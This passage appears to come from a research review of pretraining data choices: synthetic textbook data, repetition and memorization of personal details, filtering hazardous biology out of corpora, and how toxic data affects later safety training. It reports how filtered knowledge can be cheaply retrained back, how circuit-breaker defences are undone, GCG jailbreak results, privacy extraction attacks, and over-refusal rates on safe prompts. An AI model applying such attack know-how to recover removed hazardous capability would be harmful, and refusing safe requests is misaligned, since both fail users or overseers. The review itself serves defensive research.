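Microsoft's phi models are the best-known case for the claim that quality can replace scale. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) introduced phi-1, a model that writes Python code. Phi-1 beat almost all open models on coding benchmarks, although it was a tenth of their size and used a hundredth as much data. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) applied the idea to common sense and general knowledge. It introduced phi-1.5, which was trained on phi-1's seven billion tokens and about 20 billion new synthetic tokens covering 20,000 chosen topics. All of this data was written by models except for six billion tokens of filtered code from phi-1's training set.

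The training run for phi-4 was no longer small. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about ten trillion tokens. They had models turn passages from the web, books and code into exercises and discussions, then criticize and revise the results. They also collected questions and generated several answers to each. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent.

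Abdin and colleagues say synthetic text made up most of phi-4's training data, but they had only about 400 billion tokens of it. If it supplied half of the ten trillion training tokens, the model trained on it about 12 times.

The table compares phi-4 with the phi-3 model of the same size and with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as phi-4's teacher.

| Test | phi-3 14B | phi-4 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
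| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 reasons much better than phi-3 but answers fewer factual questions correctly. Some of the drop on SimpleQA may come from later fine-tuning, because a model that has learned to decline questions makes fewer lucky guesses. Straight after pretraining, before this fine-tuning, phi-4 scored 8.9 points higher than phi-3 on MATH and 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA, so the new data improved reasoning without adding general knowledge. This is probably because textbooks explain common ideas many times and mention obscure facts rarely or never.

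Benchmark gains can also come from test questions that were in the training data. In the *Hubble* experiment, Wei and colleagues found that inserting a question and its answer just once raised accuracy on that question in three benchmarks, with little or no improvement on unseen questions. Abdin and colleagues removed text that overlapped with benchmarks from phi-4's training corpus. They also tested phi-4 on American mathematics competitions from November 2024, held after they had collected their training data. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, so contamination is not a good explanation for its mathematical ability.

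Phi's results are harder to separate from the larger models behind them. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier phi models largely distilled GPT-4, meaning they learned to imitate a model that had itself trained on far more text. Phi-4 beat its teacher model on GPQA and MATH, so its training did more than copy it. But someone with only a small corpus, and no large model to expand it, could not repeat the experiment.

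### Quality and quantity in controlled experiments

Kang and colleagues compared synthetic and web text while holding model size and the number of training tokens fixed. They trained over 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They scored the models by their loss on Wikipedia text and 14 other kinds of English writing, which tests breadth better than exam questions do.

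Synthetic text worked best as a supplement to web text. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse than models trained on an unfiltered web crawl. A mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook the crawl after about 20 billion tokens, though its advantage appeared to shrink as models grew. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind the crawl. Training only on rephrased pages was no better than training on ordinary ones, but when rephrased pages made up a third of the mixture, the model reached the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets.

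Strict filtering has a similar limit. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filters help mainly by removing bad pages, because a small set of excellent pages lacks variety. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested looser filters than usual and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested how a stricter selection threshold affects performance. They mixed selected pages with ordinary web text and measured how well small models predicted high-quality text. The top 5% of pages gave the best results up to about five billion training tokens, after which the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

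Repetition explains the difference. The number of passes through the selected pages is

passes = (their share of training) × (training tokens) / (tokens in the selection)

The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. Even if it made up a tenth of a 30-billion-token training run, the model would train on it about 115 times.

### How many passes are useful

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes through a corpus were almost as good as new text, but further passes helped much less. Some developers use this as a guide. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that trained four times on 570 billion tokens of selected web text, for a total of 2.28 trillion.

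More passes can help if only part of the corpus repeats, since the fresh text limits overfitting (fitting the training text so closely that predictions on new text get worse). Sedova and colleagues found that a scarce source could be worth repeating 15 to 20 times. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that about five passes worked best for mathematics, and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. The two studies used different models and mixtures, so their results do not give a single rule.

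Trial runs can also mislead, because a data mixture that repeats little in a short experiment may repeat many times in the full run (*Repetition Mismatch*, 2026). Li, Gu and colleagues suggest testing a smaller model with the same number of training tokens per parameter as the full run. In their experiments, larger models tolerated slightly more repetition when this ratio stayed fixed.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model a developer could train on a very small corpus, 200 million tokens of web text, with unlimited computing power. With the usual settings, the loss eventually rose as they added parameters or passes over the text. They then increased weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, to as much as 32 times its usual value. With this change, larger models kept improving, and the best ones were trained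 for eight or 16 passes. The researchers also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling).

| Method | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembling, unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 |

The last two figures are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the lowest loss. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

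The gains carried over to benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by an average of 9% on three tests of science and common sense. In a separate experiment on mathematics, an ensemble of eight models, each trained further on four billion tokens, scored 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. However, these tests cover skills and common knowledge, and no training method can recover an obscure fact that the small corpus doesn't contain.

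Kim and colleagues did not measure memorization. Stronger weight decay might reduce it, but the ensembles worked best when each model was trained for twice as many passes over the data with half as much weight decay. Kim and colleagues suggest that this leaves each model more overfitted, which is probably bad for privacy.

Adding rewritten text to a small corpus is an alternative to training on the same text more times. In an experiment from *Recycling the Web* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens by making eight passes through a 34.5-billion-token selection. Its MMLU score rose from 42.6% to 49.9% when half the passes were replaced by training on an equal amount of rewritten web text. But rewriting offers little protection for personal details. In *Hubble*, an attacker who knew the rest of a biography could pick out the missing detail 100% of the time when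 the model had trained on exact copies and 89% when it had trained on paraphrases.

### Memorization by type of text

*Hubble* provides the most direct evidence on repetition and privacy, because Wei and colleagues controlled how many times they inserted each text into the training data. They trained one model with the inserted texts and one without for each combination of two model sizes and two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens).

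Besides biographies and book passages, the insertions included Wikipedia passages, chats and benchmark questions. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller sets used only some of these counts. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. They did not reduce the models' general performance.

The texts assigned zero copies provide a matched comparison. The table shows scores for a simple membership test that uses only the model's loss (0.5 means guessing). All the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

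| Text and model size | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions, 1B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions, 8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

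One copy in 500 billion tokens was almost undetectable. At 16 copies, the test was fairly reliable for biographies in the larger model but much less reliable in the smaller one. A developer who trains a smaller model on a smaller corpus, as Microsoft did with phi-1, may therefore avoid some of the added risk from repetition.

The models trained on 100 billion tokens memorized more. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, attacks on the eight-billion-parameter model almost always succeeded if the attacker knew most of the biography and wanted one more detail. They succeeded much less often if the attacker knew only the person's name.

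Results also varied by type of information. For heavily repeated biographies, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens chose the right email address from 15 similar ones 86% of the time. Models could complete a long identification number when given the rest of the biography, but not when given only the name.

Wei and colleagues used chats to test whether a model could connect a username with a description of the person when that description never appeared in the training data. The best result was for chats with 64 copies, where a model picked the right username from ten candidates 34% of the time. The models did little better than guessing when they had to choose a description for a username.

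Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to change the loss of the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but exact reproduction increased only with 16 or more copies.

### When the model sees the text

Wei and colleagues also trained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens to test the effect of timing. Two received all the inserted text in either the first or second half of training, and four received it in a single quarter.

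When Wei and colleagues inserted the text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized it by their tests. In versions saved during training, memorization rose while the insertions continued and then faded. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run. They therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training.

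This advice conflicts with the common practice of saving selected text for the end of training, as Olmo 3's developers did. Any personal details in that text would arrive when the model is most likely to retain them. Fading is also weaker protection than DP because it offers no guarantee. A stronger attack might recover text that these tests missed.

Removing the text after training worked poorly. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, which train a model further to make it forget chosen material. All three also damaged the model's memory of similar text it was supposed to keep.

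### Fifteen passes over a small corpus

Suppose a developer has enough computing power to train on 300 billion tokens. With a corpus of 300 billion, the model sees each page once. With a selected corpus of 20 billion, it sees each page

300 billion / 20 billion = 15 times

and a page with three leftover copies contributes 45 exposures. Each page also comes back about every 20 billion tokens, which leaves no long gap in which the model could forget it.

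If the 20 billion tokens were a random fifteenth of the larger corpus, they would contain a fifteenth of the private pages. The total number of exposures to private text would be the same, but each remaining page would be at greater risk. If each doubling of the passes roughly triples how often the model reproduces a page, as in Kandpal and colleagues' small model, 15 passes give an increase of

3^(log₂ 15) ≈ 73

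for each page. With a fifteenth as many pages, the total amount of private text the model reproduces would rise to 73/15, or about five times what it was.

To keep the total at its original level, the developer would have to make private text about a fifth as common in the selected corpus as in the original crawl. A filter that removed 95% of the private text would cut the total to about a quarter of that level, but a person whose page got through would still face a risk about 73 times higher. These numbers are rough because they extend a result for one small model over almost four doublings, but they do show that a small corpus needs a good filter for personal information as well as one for quality.

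### Safety fine-tuning after textbook-like training

Models trained on textbook-like data can still be successfully fine-tuned for safety. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) covers Microsoft's phi-3 models, whose pretraining data was also heavily curated and partly synthetic. Microsoft trained them with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a mixture of safety examples and ordinary preference data. A separate team then attacked the models, and the developers turned the weaknesses it found into new training examples. After several rounds, harmful responses to the attack team's prompts had fallen by an average of 75%.

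The finished models also recognized hateful language well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.86 on ToxiGen, compared with 0.68 for Mistral 7B and 0.57 for Gemma 7B. Their refusals were less consistent. The table shows their results on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small 7B | 96.5% | 26.4% |
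| Phi-3-medium 14B | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and far fewer safe ones. These differences can't be confidently attributed to Phi-3's textbook-style training data, because the models also differ in size, amount of pretraining and safety data. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), even Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium, which used the same safety datasets, had refusal rates on unsafe prompts that were 17.5 percentage points apart.

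There appears to be no published comparison of a textbook-trained model and a web-trained one with the same size, total training and safety fine-tuning. The closest is *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which changed the pretraining data for safety rather than educational value. When safety fine-tuned models were trained further on harmless mathematics problems, the one with ordinary pretraining became much easier to attack, while the one with safety-focused pretraining changed less. This difference cannot be attributed to clean text alone, because the method also taught the model how to treat harmful material. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found, in an artificial test world, that models can learn unsafe behaviour from entirely safe data.

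Kang and colleagues' models would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. They already include textbook-trained and web-trained versions with the same number of parameters and training tokens, so researchers would only need to fine-tune each for safety in the same way and compare how often they refuse harmful and harmless requests.

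## Filtering a subject out of pretraining and trying to bring it back

Developers can also filter a corpus by subject. For example, they can remove the hazardous parts of virology before pretraining so that a model does not learn them. Document filtering drops whole pages, while token filtering drops only the words that concern the subject.

### Why retraining is the right test

Two models can get the same low score on a virology exam for different reasons. One learned virology in pretraining, and later training taught it to decline or garble its answers. The other had no virology in its training data. The first needs only a little more training to answer correctly, because the knowledge is still in its weights, while the second has to learn the subject. Researchers tell them apart by training both on virology and measuring how much text each needs to reach a fixed score.

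Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, made a clean version of this comparison using models trained to predict the next move in chess games. Some models were never trained on how to reply when the king is in check. Others learned this skill and then lost it, either because that part of the training stopped or through unlearning. Starting from the same score, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the others to reach the target.

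A model's score before retraining was a poor predictor of how fast a skill would come back. In 207 runs with models that scored near the bottom, it correctly predicted which of two models would need less text in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. An ordinary model's performance on the skill, at the same size and level of general ability, was a better predictor and was correct in 85% of pairs.

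### Removing biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

Most later work on filtering refers back to *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used a three-step filter to remove biology from the training data that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

1. A language model read about 15,000 research papers on the subject and listed technical terms that rarely occur in general text.
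2. Software searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed and went straight into the corpus.
3. A classifier read the remaining documents, which contained at least two of the terms, and decided which ones really concerned the subject.

The classifier learned from labelled papers and from versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that it would recognize the subject outside scientific journals.

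The strong filter skipped the third step and removed every document that matched the keyword list. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the final 50 billion tokens, which contained more instructional and specialized text. Even using the classifier throughout added only 0.83% to the training computation.

O'Brien and colleagues first tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they made two stricter tests. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

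| Filter | Strict multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong (keywords only) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with the classifier added for the final part | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Random guessing would score 25%. The filtered models scored about that when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice test, they scored about ten points above guessing, perhaps because some answer options still reveal which one is correct. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated ability. MMLU scores dropped slightly under the strong filter, perhaps partly because MMLU includes questions on virology and other biology.

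The unfiltered model also knew little about the subject. To save computation, the researchers stopped training it once it got half of the original public questions right, and they say it is weaker than other open models of its size. These results therefore can't show how much a filter would reduce a strong model's knowledge of the subject.

### Retraining and supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on biology papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, or about 305 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pretraining.

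The main defence of that kind was circuit breaking, which trains low-rank adapters to scramble a model's internal activations whenever it processes text on the subject. On the multiple-choice test before retraining, it looked slightly better than filtering. But training on Wikipedia articles with no special biology content quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while leaving the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A developer who tested the models only before retraining might have picked the weaker defence.

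The 305 million tokens are a small amount, equal to 0.055% of the tokens used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat this as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 if suitable text were available. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand extra steps would cost very little. They expect the text to be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and truly hazardous material would probably require more expertise. It is still unknown how good the text must be for retraining to work.

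Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the supplied text, so it works well alongside filtering. No defence or combination of defences they tested withstood retraining and supplied text at once.

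Agents that can search the web can fetch what their training left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the page directly, so the model may add little. That argument is good for a single fact but weaker when the model can find 20 papers and explain how they fit together. The developer of a filtered model served over the internet could also make use of this ability by connecting the model to a restricted library only for trusted users.

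O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false biology documents to the final part of pretraining. The models may have learned the subject slightly more slowly when retrained, but the false documents often raised their scores before any retraining. The researchers suspect that these documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better from clues in the questions.

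### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when only one sentence concerns the subject. If it keeps many such pages, a model can still learn some of the subject from them. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. If a page about a museum mentions how surgeons "insert the catheter", the filter marks only those three words. The researchers tested two ways of treating marked words. Loss masking leaves the words in the text the model reads but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

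Rathi and Radford used features inside an existing model to label examples of medical words. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the corpus to find the rest. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and at 521 million parameters they varied how much text the filters removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

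Researchers measured the loss of ability by estimating how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the difference was only about 30 times.

The 7,000 figure is probably rough, because it seems to extend the trend well below the smallest model in the series. Computation in this kind of training grows with about the square of model size, so the smallest model used around 900 times less computation than the largest. Prediction loss may also exaggerate the effect, because a model that was never trained to predict "catheter" will give the word a low probability regardless of what it has learned about catheters.

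Exam questions avoid the second problem, and the results support the main finding. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical licensing or entrance exams. Their scores outside medicine did not noticeably fall, except for a slight drop in biology with token filtering. The token-filtered models also gave far fewer correct answers to open questions about health, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

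Rathi and Radford also trained each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of a subject towards a random vector. The table shows how many training tokens the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed, relative to the model treated with RMU.

| Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
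|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining (RMU) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models. Most of that difference disappeared almost immediately, as we would expect if unlearning had mainly hidden the knowledge.

### What later experiments found

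Several groups ran related tests in 2026. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again filtered out medicine, using models of up to one billion parameters, and counted how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. They also tried suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps on the filtered corpus, the model took one step that made some of the removed medical text less probable.

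| Method, one billion parameters | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Token filtering by removal | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 |

Token filtering again outperformed document filtering, but only by a factor of 2.2, compared with almost nine in Rathi and Radford's largest models. The studies used different model sizes and filter settings, so the advantage may depend heavily on these choices. Suppression helped much more, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size.

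These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*; 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel. The difference is probably partly due to how the studies measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller, so the unfiltered model they had to match knew less. Neither number is a general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter.

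Larger models seem to lose more from filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) trained models with 50 million to five billion parameters and removed subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Retraining on about half a million tokens per subject also recovered less in the larger models. But that amount is a smaller share of a larger model's training, so the retraining test was weaker for larger models.

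Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap widens because larger models gain more from the specialized text that the filter removes, while small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models that predict protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to three billion parameters. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models got only 36% of the usual benefit of greater size for viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins. Training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but never more than about $80.

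In tests on models with seven billion parameters, Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the Rust code from one model's training corpus. That model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at other text. They then trained it further on the full corpus, Rust included, until it had made up half of the difference. This took only 2.1% as many tokens as an unfiltered model starting from scratch had used to become equally accurate.

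Their explanation is that learning from other text partly makes up for the missing data. As models improve, the gap between ordinary and filtered models on the removed subject widens, but the filtered models also learn faster. Filtering can therefore do more damage to a large model's knowledge than to a small one's, yet take less training to undo, relative to learning the subject from scratch.

Companies have published less about their own filtering. Anthropic pretrained pairs of models, one with harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without it, using the same number of examples for both. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes the results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance* but hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, some developers said they filtered for safety, but according to O'Brien and colleagues,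 none had described their methods, how much they removed or what effect it had.

### What filters miss and what they damage

Filters make mistakes, and a few can matter a great deal. Marosi and Antal derived a formula that helps show why. Let f be the share of a skill's training examples that get past the filter. Let r compare two models without any mistakes by the filter: the odds that a model with none of the examples gets an answer right, divided by the odds for a model with all of them. Then

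odds with the filter = [f + (1 − f) × r] × odds without it

In their chess models, r fell from about 0.13 early in training to 0.015 later on. At the later stage, a perfect filter would cut the odds of a correct reply to 1.5% of normal. If a tenth of the examples got through, the odds would be

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015 ≈ 0.11

or 11% of normal, more than seven times as high. The formula predicted results well for this chess skill and for knowledge of capital cities in seven-billion-parameter models. Other skills followed the same general pattern but needed extra fitting, so the formula is only a rough guide to a subject like virology.

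Labelling errors also weakened filtering in experiments with language models. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled and treated it as safe. Their filtered models performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training.

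Roland and colleagues' own method worked better when labels were missing. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject and trains that module mainly on the subject's text. The developer can then switch the module off. With half the labels missing, the model without the module was equivalent to one given 60% of ordinary training. One training run can also serve several groups of users with different permissions, whereas filtering requires a separate model for each group.

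A developer can instead make the filter stricter. Rathi and Radford found that a strict filter can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to learn other subjects from the text that remains. But stricter filters reduced performance in every area.

Filtering usually does the most damage to neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-parameter models, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.44 and to general knowledge questions by 0.03. Token filtering raised these losses by 1.01 and 0.12, and also hurt medicine more than document filtering did. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them. Vaccine research, for example, overlaps heavily with the hazardous parts of virology.

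A model can sometimes learn from the remaining text most of what a filter was meant to remove. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games in which nobody was in check. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. Filtering probably works better for facts that do not follow from anything else, such as the result of a particular experiment, than for conclusions that a capable model can work out.

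An average score can also hide gaps in the protection. Among viral families with enough test sequences, retroviruses alone accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in predicting viral proteins in Maiwald and colleagues' largest model. A developer would need to check each part of a hazardous subject separately.

Most of these studies used stand-ins such as medicine, Rust or relatively harmless biology instead of dangerous material. The largest model studied, apart from Anthropic's, had about seven billion parameters. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become less effective again at larger scales if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

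### A subject and a person's record

Filtering out virology pages protects a stranger's phone number only if the number appears on one of them, in which case the model cannot memorize it from that page. The remaining pages may be slightly more likely to be memorized. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for a little more than one pass through the corpus to make up for the removed text, so the models saw some of the remaining pages twice.

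Later training also affects privacy protection and subject filtering differently. Someone who trains a phone number back into a model must already have the number, so they gain nothing, but someone who has virology papers they don't understand can train on them to get a model that explains them. A model pretrained with DP keeps its guarantee for a single record through any later training on other data, but DP does not remove whole subjects. Filtering can remove much of a subject, but it comes with no guarantee, only measurements of how much retraining particular models withstood.

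The methods might still complement each other, since DP would limit what a model could learn from a few pages that a filter missed, though not from thousands. No published retraining test appears to cover a model trained with both methods.

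## Whether filtered models are easier or harder to align

A model that never learned virology will still receive questions about it, and its made-up answers may mislead people. Developers therefore still need to teach a filtered model when to refuse, and researchers disagree about whether filtering makes this easier or harder.

One view is that filtering makes a model harder to align, because a model has to know what harmful material looks like to recognize and avoid it. Another is that a model that never learned the material is easier to control, because later training has nothing to suppress. Experiments support each view, but they filtered different material: some removed abusive language, some medical knowledge, and some any text that a classifier judged unsafe.

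### Early evidence from toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and the Pile after removing documents that Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated as toxic. They tried five thresholds, the loosest removing only documents that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and the strictest removing everything above 0.3. They also tried removing the least toxic documents instead.

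The filtered models produced less toxic text, but they were worse at identifying it and at answering questions in general. The reverse filter led to the best identification of toxic text. Every model had trained on labelled examples before the identification test, so this extra training did not make up for the missing text.

When the data was filtered for quality instead, identification improved, even with a filter that removed about 55% of the data, so a smaller corpus does not explain the loss.

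A developer who keeps toxic text to make a model easier to control may also keep more personal information. In the Pile, highly toxic documents were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as the average document to contain various kinds of personal information, although C4 showed no such pattern.

### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues tested whether filtering makes a model harder to align afterwards, which Longpre and colleagues did not. They trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, up to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

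They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity and had each model continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a method damages general ability.

| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
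|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan posts started out more toxic than the model trained without them, but was much less toxic after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning did little more than close the initial gap. Adding more 4chan text did not always help, since the toxicity score after DPO was 26.9 with 15% 4chan text and 29.3 with 20%.

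Steering made the largest difference. For each attention head (a part of a layer that passes information between tokens), Li and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated toxic text from other text. In the 30 heads where this separation was clearest, they then shifted the activations away from toxicity. With weak steering, the two models had almost the same loss, but the one trained on 4chan posts was less than half as toxic as the other.

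The 4chan model's advantage was less consistent on a second set, Real Toxicity Prompts. After DPO, it scored 13.0 and the clean model 29.7. But with enough steering to bring the losses to 2.85 and 2.88, it scored 14.3 and the clean model 13.3.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference of 15 requests. If the two models were equally easy to attack, and each faced its own random sample of 200 requests, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight. The result is too uncertain to show that toxic pretraining text protects against jailbreaks.

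None of these tests included further fine-tuning, so it is unknown how long the advantage lasts.

### Why rare concepts might be harder to control

Li and colleagues explain their results by how models store concepts. A model represents more features of text than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

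Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. If it spreads them evenly, at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If it places them at 0°, 80° and 100°, the first has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94.

The more entangled two features are, the more steering one also changes the other. Shifting the activations by 10 units along the toxicity direction also shifts them by 9.4 units along a feature whose overlap with that direction is 0.94, but by only 1.7 units along one whose overlap is 0.17.

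Li and colleagues tested whether rare features are more entangled by training tiny models with four-dimensional activations on 12 artificial sequences. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least 0.43. The researchers made some sequences rarer than others and trained ten models on each mixture. The rarer sequences were more entangled, but as they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other sequences, about 0.8.

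Toxicity is rare in C4, so a language model trained on it might represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated features. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each of OLMo's 384 attention heads. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher when the training data included 25% 4chan text than when it included none. But more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses only the most accurate heads. The classifiers measure how well a head distinguishes toxic text, not how much toxicity overlaps with unrelated features, so they support only part of the explanation.

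The steering results on Toxigen fit the explanation. Weak steering brought the 4chan model's toxicity below 20 and raised its loss by 0.03, whereas the clean model needed strong steering to get below 20, which raised its loss by 0.28. The results on Real Toxicity Prompts fit less well, because the 4chan model's advantage disappeared as the steering got stronger.

If rarity is the cause, DP might make it harder to steer a model away from rare kinds of harm, since DP limits what the model learns from a few examples. Nobody appears to have tested this.

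### Refusing questions about a filtered subject

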